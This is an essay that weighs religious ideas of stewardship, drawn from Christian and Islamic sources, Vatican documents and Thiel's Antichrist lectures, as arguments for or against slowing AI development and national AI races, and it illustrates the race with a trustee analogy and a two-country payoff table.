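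Jesus expresses the duty to make things fruitful most sharply in a parable in Matthew 25. A man going abroad leaves his money with three servants, giving five talents to the first, two to the second and one to the third. Even one talent was many years' wages for a labourer. The first two servants double their money by trading, while the third buries his. When the master comes home, the third servant explains that he was afraid and returns the money in full. The master calls him "wicked and slothful," gives his talent to the servant who now has ten, and has him thrown out into the darkness.

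Anyone who argues from stewardship to caution has to address the parable of the talents, in which the master condemns the third servant, who was cautious and lost nothing. Religious conservatives who favour free markets have accordingly emphasised the duty to be productive, as the Cornwall Declaration of 2000 does.

The parable supports boldness less than it appears to. The master tells the third servant that he should at least have left the money with the bankers to earn interest, which would have been about the safest use of it short of burying it. The other two servants lose nothing, and we never learn how the master would have treated a servant who doubled the money several times and then lost it all. Most commentators also take the story to be about how disciples should use what God has given them until Christ returns, so it is not a rule about land or inventions.

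A steward's duties also depend on what the steward holds. Money is for trading, and a servant who loses some can earn more. In Leviticus, the owner gives other instructions for land, including leaving it fallow one year in seven. A believer could reconcile the two duties by taking risks that might lose the owner a year's income, but not risks that might lose the whole estate. This fits the texts well, though no passage states it.

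Islamic law comes closer to an explicit rule. Llewellyn and Khalid explain that jurists weigh the benefits and harms of an act, including how likely each is. If a benefit unavoidably brings a harm of similar or greater size, averting the harm takes priority. They compare this to the precautionary principle, the policy of preventing activities that risk grave or irreversible damage. The rule favours preservation in close cases, but people still have to estimate the harm, and someone who thinks it small or unlikely can accept the rule and go ahead.

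Agreement that scripture commands care of the earth may therefore do little to settle disputes over policy. Hitzhusen found that James Watt, President Reagan's first interior secretary, became notorious for a false quotation claiming that Christ would return when the last tree fell. Watt actually said that he did not know how many generations there would be before the Lord returned, and that people must manage "with a skill to leave the resources needed for future generations." Most advocates of stewardship could agree with that statement, yet many would have opposed his policies, which Hitzhusen attributes to conservative politics rather than theology.

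### Objections to the idea of a steward

In 1992 the philosopher Clare Palmer published what may be the most forceful criticism of stewardship. *Criticisms of stewardship*, a University of Exeter teaching resource, summarizes her main arguments. She argues that it is at best an oversimplification to call the idea biblical, and that the Bible never explicitly names humans as stewards of creation. She also objects that the picture of a master who leaves a servant in charge makes God an absentee landlord. Because this picture comes from societies in which landlords had slaves to manage their property, she thinks its message "is one of power and oppression." She calls the idea that the earth needs human management "obviously a nonsense" in the light of evolution, since life existed without humans for most of its history.

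Palmer is right about the word, but the case from Leviticus does not depend on it, because the Israelites there are tenants under orders, and one of the orders is to stop work. Attfield (2023), in *Environmental Ethics and the Need for Theory*, replies that stewardship need not be managerial or centred on human beings. A steward can see independent value in nature, as he thinks the biblical writers often did, and can use some resources without regarding the world as nothing but resources. That answers the charge that stewards must exploit nature, but it does not quite answer the complaint that they are still in charge. Francis gives the best reply to that complaint. Humans already have the power to ruin other creatures' lives, whatever they call themselves, and the question is whether that power comes with any conditions.

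Stewardship was at first the main Christian response to the environmental crisis, but according to Simmons, in *What Christian Environmental Ethics Can Learn from Stewardship's Critics and Competitors*, two waves of criticism thoroughly discredited it among Christian ethicists. One of its chief rivals, the land ethic, which extends moral concern to soils, waters, plants and animals, was losing support at the same time. Stewardship has lasted much better in churches than among scholars.

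Even people who accept the role of steward may not be competent to fill it. The theologian Stephen Webb has written that nature "is largely under our control," and a reasonable question on the Exeter page is whether that includes earthquakes and volcanoes. Llewellyn and Khalid doubt that anyone can ever safely manage the earth's living systems, and would rather people managed their own desires, economies and politics. People can have the power to wreck a system they do not understand, just as a child can break a watch without being able to repair it. This objection counts mostly against the duty to make the earth fruitful, since improving something usually takes more knowledge than leaving it alone. It counts less against the duty to preserve it, although repairing damage takes knowledge too.

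Stewardship is also hard to explain to someone who does not believe in an owner. The geneticist R. J. Berry edited a 2006 collection on stewardship that raises the question of whether we can be responsible for something without acknowledging an owner. Attfield thinks that stewards can answer to God or to "the community of moral agents," meaning everyone capable of acting rightly or wrongly. But in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Attfield granted that secular stewardship lacks metaphysical grounds and the corresponding motivation, and argued that belief in God supplies both. This seems right about motivation, because the community of moral agents consists of the people using the property, and the unborn, who have the most to lose, can't hold anyone to account.

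Duties to future generations raise a further puzzle, which Attfield takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a society can use up its resources and live very well for a century, then be much poorer permanently, or it can conserve them and live decently throughout. Most people think it should conserve. But the policy it chooses will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century the two policies will have produced entirely different people. Using up the resources doesn't make those born into the poorer world worse off, because they would not exist if the society had conserved. Parfit and Attfield conclude that we have duties concerning whoever will be alive, even though we owe them to nobody in particular. Religious stewardship offers a simpler answer, that the wrong is done to God, who owns the earth and exists whichever policy the society chooses.

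Believing that God owns the earth does not settle who should benefit from it, however. In Leviticus, God speaks to one people about one country. Francis, quoting John Paul II, says that God gave the earth to the whole human race "without excluding or favouring anyone," and that whoever owns part of it should administer it for the good of all. Llewellyn and Khalid ask whether we can aim only at the well-being of our own nation and presume that other nations will not suffer. They call any ultimate aim short of the good of all beings a travesty of their faith. Yet a president takes an oath to one country and may believe that God has put its safety in his hands. He could accept that the earth is the Lord's and expect to answer for how he governed, but still think that he will answer only for his own people.

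## The view that stewardship supports restraint on AI

A president who believes he will answer to God only for his own people would still have failed them if everyone on earth died. Believers who disagree about what God has entrusted to whom can therefore agree on a duty not to lose everything. The religious argument for restraint on AI starts from that duty and has four steps:

- Humanity and its future belong to God, and the people alive now hold them in trust.
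- A trustee may put part of an estate at risk but may not stake all of it.
- The developers of the most capable AI systems cannot yet rule out a disaster that would lose everything.
- Developers therefore owe God, and everyone else, a slower pace and outside supervision.

The claim about developers is empirical, and developers have supplied much of the evidence for it, including the employees' statement of July 2026 and Amodei's warnings about swarms of agents. John Wyatt, the scientist who thinks talk of extinction is overblown, would reject the claim as it stands but could accept a version about catastrophic damage. The rest of the argument depends on what trustees may do and what God owns.

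### Why a trustee refuses a favourable bet

Suppose a trustee manages an estate for unborn heirs, and someone offers a bet with a 90% chance of tripling the estate and a 10% chance of losing all of it. The bet's expected value, the average of its results weighted by their likelihood, is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0, or 2.7 times the stake. An investor with a thousand separate estates should take the bet on every one, because about 900 would triple and easily cover the losses. The trustee should refuse because there is only one estate.

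One reason for restraint is that the heirs would bear the loss and cannot agree to the risk. Another is that a trustee can rebuild an estate after losing half of it, but not after losing all of it. Suppose each new generation of trustees takes the same bet, with a 90% chance of tripling the estate and a 10% chance of losing everything. After ten generations the expected value is about 20,600 times the original estate, but the chance that the heirs have anything is only about 35%. The average is so high because the estate has grown about 59,000-fold in the cases where it survives. After thirty generations the chance of having anything is about 4%.

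Courts take a similar view. A trustee who speculates in breach of trust must generally repay any losses and give up any profits. That deterrent would be useless against a disaster that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to enforce it.

The trustee objects to the size of the stake. Most heirs would think it reasonable to put a tenth of the estate on the same bet, which would leave the estate at either 1.2 or 0.9 times its original value, and 1.17 times on average.

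AI development is hard to divide in this way, because a system that escaped human control might not limit the damage to a tenth of what is at stake. Pacing is an attempt to turn one large bet into a series of smaller ones, with a chance to stop after each. It can also appeal to people who care only about expected value. If waiting a year lowered the chance of total loss from 10% to 5% and reduced the prize by 3%, the expected value would rise from 2.7 to about 2.76. The case for waiting then depends on whether the extra time would lower the risk. By Lifland's estimate, the wait in Amodei's plan would gain little time, and a company that waits alone may lose its lead to a less careful one.

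The example is also simpler than the real choice. The trustee's estate is safe if he refuses the bet, but humanity would still face pandemics and nuclear war without more advanced AI. If the estate had a 15% chance of burning down anyway, and the winnings would pay to fireproof it, the trustee might be right to accept. The rule also can't be that a trustee must refuse any bet with some chance of total loss. Almost any action has a tiny chance of ending in catastrophe, so a trustee who followed that rule could do nothing, and the argument therefore needs a way to decide how much risk is too much.

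### Whether humanity is part of the estate

Stewardship usually means caring for the earth on God's behalf. Human extinction might leave the earth in good order, and White's lilies and sparrows might do better without us. Stewardship is therefore a weak reason to prevent human extinction, unless humanity is itself among the things God has entrusted to us.

Christian ethics offers other reasons for restraint. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), Riedener, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, derived three such reasons from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work still shapes Catholic moral teaching. The paper deals mainly with cases in which humanity dies out through its own actions and no other intelligence takes its place.

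Aquinas taught that God gave people natural inclinations that show them what they are for, including an inclination to have and raise children. He thought the duty to do so falls on "the multitude," so some people may stay celibate. But if humanity died out, it would fail in this duty and lose every other good that people could achieve. Riedener calls self-inflicted extinction "a total moral failure of us as a species."

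The argument that bears most directly on AI concerns pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. A proud person, in his sense, reaches for powers that belong to God, including decisions about life and death. Riedener argues that if a technology people could not control wiped them out, they would have overestimated their mastery of it and in effect decided against the lives of everyone who might have come after them. The charge of pride seems too harsh on a developer who took every known precaution and was unlucky, but it is fair if the developer was careless, since Aquinas also held that someone who kills by accident, without taking due care, is in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide.

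Riedener's argument from the value of humanity is the one that counts people among the things entrusted to stewards. Aquinas thought humans were the most valuable bodily creatures because only they can know God and so bear his image. For Aquinas, a world of flourishing societies differs in kind from a world with one lizard enjoying the sun, whereas a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by total welfare, sees only a difference of degree. On Aquinas's view, human extinction would destroy the best part of what God made. The argument does not need his belief that animals exist for human use, which Riedener hopes Christians will reject.

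Utilitarians have their own reason to worry about extinction because of the number of future lives at stake. If ten billion people at a time could live good hundred-year lives for another billion years, there would be 100 million billion future people. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth about a billion lives. But someone who reasons only this way should accept the 90% bet if it would triple the number of good future lives. Riedener holds that avoiding self-inflicted extinction is a strict duty, that Christians can't make up for neglecting it by giving generously to the poor, and that they may not kill, lie or steal to reduce the risk.

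Riedener's test for how much risk is too much comes from the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine sometimes permits a person to cause a harm that he foresees but does not intend, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. Whether it permits the harm depends on how much good and harm he expects, and on whether he could get the same good in a less harmful way. Riedener thinks that people who go on developing dangerous technologies as they do now fail this test, because safer courses would keep most of the benefit. Aquinas wrote that bad consequences which follow "by accident and seldom" do not make an action worse, which would excuse many unlikely disasters. Riedener replies that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if it kills someone below only 5% of the time. By this test, a trustee should refuse a gamble when a safer course would keep most of the benefit, which is a more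 workable rule than refusing every gamble.

The duty falls most directly on those whose actions might cause extinction, such as AI laboratories, and on governments that could stop them. Riedener extends it to everyone by treating humanity as a single agent. But churchgoers who don't develop AI would be preventing other people's wrongdoing, which is usually a weaker duty. Riedener proposed research and global measures for peace, sustainability and AI safety. Using his argument to support slower AI development requires the further premise that slowing down makes people safer.

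Even believers who accept the duty may feel little for descendants a thousand years away. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, an article for a Catholic publication, draws on scripture and the early church writers to help Christians feel morally connected to these descendants and so more willing to make the sacrifices that protecting the future demands.

### The Vatican's note of January 2025

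Riedener left open what we should think if AI replaced humanity, and asked whether the universe might be "more valuable if inhabited by a more perfect form of reason." *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval, offers an answer. It holds that AI performs tasks but does not think, and that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would only be carrying out functions. If so, a universe of machines would contain nothing in God's image, and replacement by AI would be as great a loss as human extinction from any other cause. People who suspect that a machine could really understand things will find this less convincing.

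The cardinals start from the command to till and keep the earth, and say that people should use their intelligence and technical skill "in the stewardship of the created world." They use the word "stewardship" mostly to encourage science and technology, through which they think people glorify God. They use it again when discussing the energy and water that AI consumes, but not when discussing existential risk.

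The cardinals discuss this in the section on warfare. They argue that it is a small step from machines that can kill autonomously to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and note that some AI researchers fear for the survival of whole regions or of humanity. They write that this danger "demands serious attention," but they are more concerned about what malicious people might do with the technology. They call AI an extension of human power and think past atrocities are enough warning of how people could misuse it.

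The cardinals come closer to the loss of control in a passage on responsibility, where they grant that people's ability to control AI models "may effectively diminish" as the models become better at learning independently. Yet in the same paragraph they write that these systems ultimately pursue goals humans have assigned to them. Many safety researchers doubt this, because they fear that training can give a system goals nobody chose. If the cardinals are right, the main remedy for a dangerous system is to give it better instructions and hold its owners responsible.

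The cardinals' general advice on policy also differs from the trustee's. Because people can't always predict the effects of AI, the cardinals want individuals, companies and governments to respond as those effects become clearer. This is sensible for most technologies, including most uses of AI. A school that finds its pupils relying too much on a chatbot can change its rules the next term. But the advice is bad for any harm that would leave nobody able to respond. The cardinals do call for a clear stand against technologies that inherently threaten human life, but they apply this mainly to weapons.

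### Pope Leo's encyclical of May 2026

*Magnifica Humanitas* has more authority than the note because it is the pope's own teaching. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to industrial capitalism by defending workers' right to earn a living wage and form associations.

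In paragraph 9, Leo treats human discoveries as talents, and so as part of what God has entrusted to people. In the parable of the talents, a servant is punished for burying his money, so the comparison by itself supports using a discovery rather than shelving it.

Leo gives his reasons for restraint much later, in paragraph 98, where he describes AI as "cultivated" and poorly understood. "Cultivated" is apt because engineers write the software that trains a model, but its abilities develop during training, and its makers often learn what it can do only by testing it. This supports the claim that developers can't rule out a disaster, since they can hardly vouch for something they don't understand. It also gives them good reason to try a new model on a small scale first.

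In paragraph 106, Leo presents a slower pace as responsible care, which is very close to the trustee's conclusion. In an argument with religious enthusiasts for technology, this answers the charge that going slowly is a kind of neglect, since a steward who waits until he understands a system is still doing his job.

In paragraph 107, Leo discusses the limits of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers may fail to get the behaviour they want, and people could then lose control of the system. Even if they succeed, the system will carry out its owner's aims, however selfish. Better engineering might solve the problem of control, but it would not stop an owner from using the system selfishly.

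In paragraph 110, Leo calls for "disarming" AI by ending the race for dominance. People could still use AI for other purposes. His position conflicts with competitive nationalism, which accepts limits only if they do not endanger a country's lead. His fifth chapter deals with weapons and with political realism, the doctrine that states must seek power because they cannot rely on one another's morals or promises. A realist would say that one side cannot end a race by itself.

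Leo addresses the loss of control, at least through its causes. He writes about systems that people do not understand and about the limits of alignment, and he treats going slower as a duty of care. The cardinals mentioned diminishing control sixteen months earlier, but they considered malicious people the more pressing danger. Neither document contains a detailed argument like Riedener's for why extinction would be a special kind of wrong.

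The encyclical's case for restraint seems to rest less on stewardship than on human dignity and fear of concentrated power. The subtitle is about "safeguarding the human person," and Leo chose the anniversary of a letter about workers and the owners of industry. His demand to end the race for dominance doesn't depend on stewardship, since domination is bad for the people who live under it whoever owns the world. On their own, the stewardship passages would offer mixed guidance, encouraging people to use their talents but also to go carefully.

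The difference affects which policies a Catholic might support. A trustee who worries only about losing the estate could accept a safe AI system controlled by one company, but someone who worries about domination could not. Giving everyone free access to powerful models would spread power, but it might also make it easier for a small group to build a biological weapon. Pacing laws could also reduce the danger of catastrophe while concentrating power, if David Sacks is right that the costs of audits favour the largest firms. A Catholic who accepts both arguments would want strict limits on the largest developers and some check on the government agencies that enforce them.

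### Whether a human invention falls under the trust

An obvious objection is that stewards look after what God made, and people made AI. The Vatican cardinals describe AI as a product of human intelligence and "a creation of human hands," and warn that people who treat it as something greater are making an idol. If stewardship covers only forests, rivers and animals, it would seem not to apply to software.

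The best reply to the objection that AI is a human creation is that the trust covers whatever AI might damage. Someone who builds a bonfire in their garden owns the fire, but not the neighbour's house that it might burn down. This reply holds whatever one believes about the nature of AI, and it is enough for the trustee's argument, which is about the safety of humanity.

A second reply is that human inventions also come from God. The cardinals write that all scientific and technological achievements are ultimately God's gifts, and Leo's comparison of discoveries to talents fits this view. AI itself would then be part of what God entrusts to people. But this reply supports rapid development at least as much as restraint, because someone who thinks of AI as a gift may feel obliged to develop it as far and as fast as possible. Advocates of restraint would do better to rely on the bonfire argument.

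### Whether God would allow extinction

Some Christians may think that God would never let humanity die out. People are made in his image, and Christ's redemption of them might seem pointless if they perished a couple of thousand years later. In Genesis 9:11, God also promises that a flood will never again destroy all life. If God guarantees survival, the trustee can take the bet because there is no 10% chance of losing the estate.

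Riedener answers with an analogy to road accidents. Christians who believe that every accident accords with God's will still check their brakes and stop at red lights, and Aquinas says they must take such care. Their faith may comfort them whatever happens, but they can't infer from it whether the brakes will hold. Riedener adds that God has permitted all the misery in history, so he could presumably permit extinction too. The promise in Genesis concerns a flood, and the book of Revelation describes the nations gathering for war just before the earth and heavens disappear.

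Someone could reply that extinction is unlike a road accident, because scripture promises a future for humanity and promises no one a safe drive home. But even a person who was sure that humanity would survive would not know how. God might preserve people through their own caution, just as he might feed them through their own farming, and a farmer who trusts God for the harvest still has to sow. The belief that God will prevent extinction also gives no assurance against a disaster that kills half the world. (Whether believers actually become less careful when they think God is in control is a separate matter, which psychologists have studied.)

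### The cost of delayed cures

The most serious objection is that restraint leads to preventable deaths. The Vatican cardinals think AI has "immense potential" in medicine and expect it to help doctors with diagnosis, offer new treatments and bring good care to people who are isolated or poor. If a more capable system would find a cure for a common cancer, people it could have saved would die with each year of delay. A steward who let them die to protect future generations that may never exist would resemble the servant in the parable who buried his talent.

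Riedener compares reckless development to a driver who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. This makes the objection too easy to dismiss, because curing cancer matters more than a meeting. A fairer comparison is an ambulance driver, who may break the speed limit to save a patient but may not drive through a crowd. How fast the driver should go depends on how full the road is and how well the brakes work, and nobody has good measurements of either for AI.

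Riedener also claimed that measures to reduce the risk would hardly affect the benefits of new technology. That was plausible for the research and safety measures he had in mind in 2021, but it is less plausible for a long pause, which would delay some treatments. Pacing rules would delay fewer benefits than a pause, since hospitals and researchers could keep using existing models and specialised medical programs while the rules held back only the most capable new systems. They would still delay some benefits, and the loss would grow with each year of delay.

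A trust can be a useful model for stewardship because many trusts have both living and future beneficiaries. A widow might receive the income from an estate while she lives, with the capital going to her grandchildren. The trustee must be fair to both, so he may not starve the widow to enrich the grandchildren or spend their capital on her. People who are ill now have a real claim on the benefits of AI, and a steward who slowed its development without considering how the delay would affect them would be failing some of the trust's beneficiaries. But their claim is on the income, and it does not entitle anyone to risk the capital on their behalf, especially if the same cures are likely to arrive a few years later by a safer route.

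## The view that stewardship feeds a national AI race

In an open letter of 21 May 2025, two American evangelical leaders urged President Trump to win the AI race, a year before Pope Leo called for an end to the race for dominance in AI. Samuel Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. Johnnie Moore, who founded a public relations firm, had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign. In the letter, which is included in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), they told Trump that he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and wrote, "There is no alternative. We must win." They added that it must not be "a victory at any cost." They wanted the country to develop AI quickly to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not to build "autonomous smarter-than-human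 machines that nobody knows how to control."

The letter helps show how strong the pull of the race is because the evangelical leaders who wrote it were worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk, had representatives pass the letter to journalists, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. If religious leaders who fear uncontrollable machines still treat winning as compulsory, leaders without that fear will probably be quicker to treat it that way.

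Moore and Rodriguez treated Trump's office as something God had entrusted to him, though they did not use the word "stewardship." A believer can move from that idea to supporting a national AI race by holding that Christians have a duty to build, that God has entrusted the nation with its power, or that the rival is unfit to hold such power.

### The duty to build

The parable of the talents suggests that a steward who leaves a discovery unused has failed. The most active advocates of this view in AI work at Gloo, a Colorado company that sells software to churches and religious charities. Gloo's *On Earth as It Is in Heaven*, an account of a gathering of Christians in technology, bases the view on the belief that people made in God's image are "made to create." In November 2026, Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* quoted Steele Billings, the president of Gloo's AI business,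 as saying that "we are called to shape" AI. Pat Gelsinger, Gloo's executive chairman, had urged Christians a year earlier to "run to AI," according to ChurchLeaders' *AI Conference Explores How Christians Can Shape the Future of Tech*.

They also argue from recent history. At a May 2025 event covered by Wycliffe Global Alliance (2025), a technology executive said of Christians and social media, "We didn't show up, and look at what we got." The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has taken a similar position in a resolution, quoted by The Christian Post, that Christians "must proactively engage and shape these emerging technologies."

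The comparison with social media is doubtful because those companies earned money by holding people's attention, and a few more religious engineers would probably not have changed that. Gloo also profits when churches turn to AI, though its executives could still be right.

A duty to shape AI does not imply a duty to hurry. Gelsinger's example of good shaping was a benchmark to test whether a system steers a suicidal person towards a human counsellor. Engineers can do that work on existing models, and slower development of new ones would give them more time for it. People also shape a technology by limiting it, for example through laws that require trials of new drugs.

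The duty to build becomes a duty to race only if the leading developer sets the values that everyone else must live with. The executive at the Wycliffe event came close to saying this when he described developers embedding values in their models. But he concluded that AI must be open, meaning that anyone could use and adapt it. Openness would be a poor way to win a national race, since a Chinese laboratory could download the same model. On its own, the duty to build gives Christians a reason to take part in AI but does not settle how fast they should go or for which country.

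### The nation as the thing entrusted

Ronald Reagan believed that "by a divine plan this nation was placed between the two oceans" for people who loved freedom. Peter Robinson read the line in a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford. If God set America apart, its power is part of what its leaders hold in trust, and a president who let a rival overtake it would be breaking his promise to protect that power.

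Moore and Rodriguez noted that Trump had returned to the presidency just as AI was maturing, and took this as a sign of God's purpose. But the timing can't show which policy God prefers. Paul wrote in Romans 13, when Nero was emperor, that every ruling authority comes from God. Christians who apply that verse to Trump have to apply it to Xi Jinping as well, so divine appointment can't establish which of them should lead in AI.

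They also told Trump that God had positioned him for "such a time as this." The phrase comes from the book of Esther, in which the Persian king's minister plans to kill all the Jews. Mordecai suggests to his cousin Esther, the Jewish queen, that she may have become queen for this moment, and asks her to risk her life by pleading with the king. He also warns her that if she keeps silent, help will come from somewhere else and she will perish. In the verse, the office-holder is replaceable and her task is to save people from slaughter, so a preacher could quote it just as aptly to urge Trump to halt a dangerous training run.

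Scripture's main example of an entrusted country supports this. In Leviticus, God settles Israel on land he owns and threatens exile if it disobeys him. A believer who sees America as a second Israel would therefore expect God to judge it by how it used its power, and could hardly think its only duty was to keep that power. Moore and Rodriguez seem to have partly accepted this, because they told Trump of his appointment in order to ask him for something. Their argument can still mislead readers who overlook the conditions attached to the appointment.

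### The rival as unfit to hold power

A believer can also support the race without giving America any special place in God's plans, if they think the Chinese Communist Party would use a lead in AI badly. There is serious evidence for that view. In a March letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), lawmakers asked Trump to seek the release of Ezra Jin Mingri, a pastor whom the Chinese authorities had detained in October 2025 with other leaders of the Zion Church. The National Catholic Register's *Here's How AI Is Being Used to Persecute Christians* describes a Christian book group that tried to recommend *The Imitation of Christ*, a fifteenth-century devotional book, on the messaging app WeChat. The app blocked the word "Christ," and the group could share the title only by swapping a letter for a number. Faulkner's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Is Being Used to Persecute Christians* quotes Stephen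 Schneck, chair of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, warning of "brand new ways for the repression of religion."

Some writers extend this argument to the world as a whole. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a commentator in The Washington Stand, a news site of the conservative Christian lobby Family Research Council, wrote that the nation leading in AI may write the "rules, values, and assumptions of the 21st century." In *The Stark Choice*, Kaufmann (2025) called AI a contest for "the soul of global governance."

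This is the most persuasive of the three arguments, because it can move someone who cares as much about Chinese Christians as about American ones. It still has gaps. The evidence shows what China's government does at home with the tools it has, so predictions about how it would run the world are less certain. An American lead would not free Pastor Jin, and WeChat's filter would work just as well if American laboratories were two years ahead. Lynn White's doubt about trustees who judge their own cases also applies, since the Americans who find China unfit to lead propose that America lead instead.

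China would not take the lead if it and America slowed down together. The Chinese government's conduct is a good reason for America not to slow down alone, but it doesn't justify refusing a joint slowdown that each side could verify.

### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has given religious conservatives a reason to distrust joint AI slowdowns too. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who will rule the world shortly before its end. Thiel thinks fear of catastrophe could bring such a ruler to power.

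Thiel set out the argument in his Hoover Institution interview with Robinson. Around 1900, the novelists Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson described an Antichrist who takes over the world, but neither convincingly explained how. Thiel argued that since 1945 people have feared weapons that could end civilisation, and that this fear might lead them to accept a world government that promised to control those weapons. The Antichrist would therefore gain power "by talking about Armageddon all the time." Thiel connected this with 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where sudden destruction comes while people are saying "peace and safety." He said a state would in some sense have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI.

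Thiel did not deny that the technologies were dangerous, but he thought giving them up was more dangerous, because people in a society without growth would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and their politics would become totalitarian. He said people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, but far more about the Antichrist, because hardly anyone worried about him.

In September 2025 Peter Thiel developed the argument in four private lectures in San Francisco, and reporters obtained recordings. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called the Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science." He used the phrase "legionnaires of the Antichrist" for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants to stop the development of superintelligence.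 He said they argued for world government in order to stop science. This was unfair to Bostrom at least, whose paper on the subject is about what it would take to survive if some future technology made civilisation's destruction likely by default.

Some accounts go beyond what Thiel has said. In the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe had written an essay portraying the Antichrist as a technology and climate regulator. The essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and his long quarrel with the liberal theologian Hans Küng. Thiel and Wolfe think Benedict believed he was living in the end times, and they compare Küng's plan for an ethic that all religions could share with the Antichrist's promise of peace. They mention AI once, in a list of dangers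 that frighten the young, and write nothing about regulating it. The remark about legionnaires comes from the 2025 recordings.

The record does support the claim that Thiel fears a world state created out of panic. He has not argued that every AI law serves the Antichrist, and a national law on audits and waiting periods, such as the one Amodei proposed, would not create a world state. But listeners who have heard him call safety researchers legionnaires may not make that distinction.

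Thiel's argument isn't competitive nationalism either, because he fears victory by a world government more than victory by a rival country. He told Robinson that the United States was a natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the *katechon*, the restrainer in 2 Thessalonians who holds the Antichrist back. He does miss the anti-communism of the Cold War, when, in his words, "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse." People who excuse haste by pointing to China reason the same way. But he contributes to a race mainly by making the treaty that might end it look worse than the race itself.

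Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, and several Catholic writers answered him. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that a writer in *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, thought Thiel's description of the Antichrist would fit anyone who places limits on progress. Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on technology, saw a "political heresy" in Thiel's project. Magister's *Christian or Heretic?* quotes Benanti's argument that institutions that adopt Palantir's technology implicitly accept that people can't govern themselves and need an elite to impose order.

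In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, the Jesuit Spadaro (2026) gave the most useful reply because he accepted much of what Thiel fears. He agreed that technology could be used for total control and that "peace" can be a cover for injustice. But he thought Thiel's remedies, which include faster development, less regulation and competition among powers, would make total control more likely. A government in a race has strong reasons to build surveillance systems, and a future tyrant could take them over.

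The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver objected to the idea of a holy restrainer, or *katechon*. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, Palaver introduced Thiel decades ago to the ideas of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who made the *katechon* a political concept. Palaver's *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) traces the concept to archaic religion and warns Christians against making any political power sacred. His argument counts against seeing America as God's chosen restrainer, but it doesn't address what a government should do about a rival that refuses to slow down.

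Other Christians were friendlier to Thiel. The Appia Institute's *Peter Thiel & Co.'s Need for Theology* (2026) called the criticism theologically relevant but badly timed, and said Catholics should talk to him. The Washington Stand's *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026) disagreed with some of his theology but declined to side with the protesters in Rome.

Lichtenberg accuses Thiel of self-interest because Thiel's Antichrist, as Lichtenberg reads it, looks much like the people who would regulate Thiel's companies. The charge is a good reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it can't refute the argument. The better test is whether two countries could escape a race without creating the world state Thiel fears.

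### A race between two countries

Suppose only two countries can build advanced AI, and each must choose whether to pace its development or race. The gains below are in arbitrary units, and a catastrophe leaves both countries with nothing. Expected gains account for the chance of catastrophe.

| Choices | Risk of catastrophe | Gains without catastrophe | Expected gains | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
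| Both pace | 1% | 50 each | 49.5 each | 99 |
| One races | 10% | 80 for the racer, 10 for the other | 72 and 9 | 81 |
| Both race | 20% | 50 each | 40 each | 80 |

A steward who answers only for one nation would race whatever the rival did. If the rival paces, racing is worth 72 to the nation and pacing 49.5. If the rival races, racing is worth 40 and pacing only 9. If both countries had such leaders, each would end up with 40 when each could have had 49.5, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

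This can happen even if neither leader is greedy or careless. If the rival paces, racing alone remains the better choice for the nation until its risk reaches about 38%, because 80 × 0.62 is 49.6. A leader who loved his people and calculated correctly could therefore accept more than a one-in-three chance of killing them all.

The trustee who refuses to stake a whole estate would reject that calculation. If his first concern is to avoid losing everything, he should pace even if he answers for only one nation, because racing would raise that risk from 1% to 10% if the rival paces, and from 10% to 20% if the rival races. So believing that God has entrusted the nation to its leaders is not enough to justify racing. A leader must also be willing to gamble the nation's existence, or think that living under the rival would be as bad as extinction. If he thinks the latter, pacing while the rival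 races means certain ruin, but racing too brings only a 20% chance of it.

A steward who answers for all humanity adds up the gains of both countries. If the rival paces, the combined gain is 99 from pacing and 81 from racing. If the rival races, it is 81 from pacing and 80 from racing. This steward therefore paces whatever the rival does.

That second margin is very small. The total of 81 assumes that a world led by the rival alone is worth 90 if it avoids catastrophe, the same as a world led by one's own country. Someone who has read about the Zion Church may think a world led by the rival is worth only 60, because the leading power would suppress religion and rule without consent. The expected value of pacing alone then falls to 54, against 80 for racing, so the steward of all humanity races if the rival does. Any value below about 89 gives the same result. So does a mutual race with a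 15% risk instead of 20%, even with no distrust of the rival, because the total for racing rises to 85.

A steward who holds the trust for all humanity rather than one nation, as Francis and *Al-Mizan* urge, can still race against a rival who seems both determined and dangerous. This is the strongest case for the view that stewardship feeds a race.

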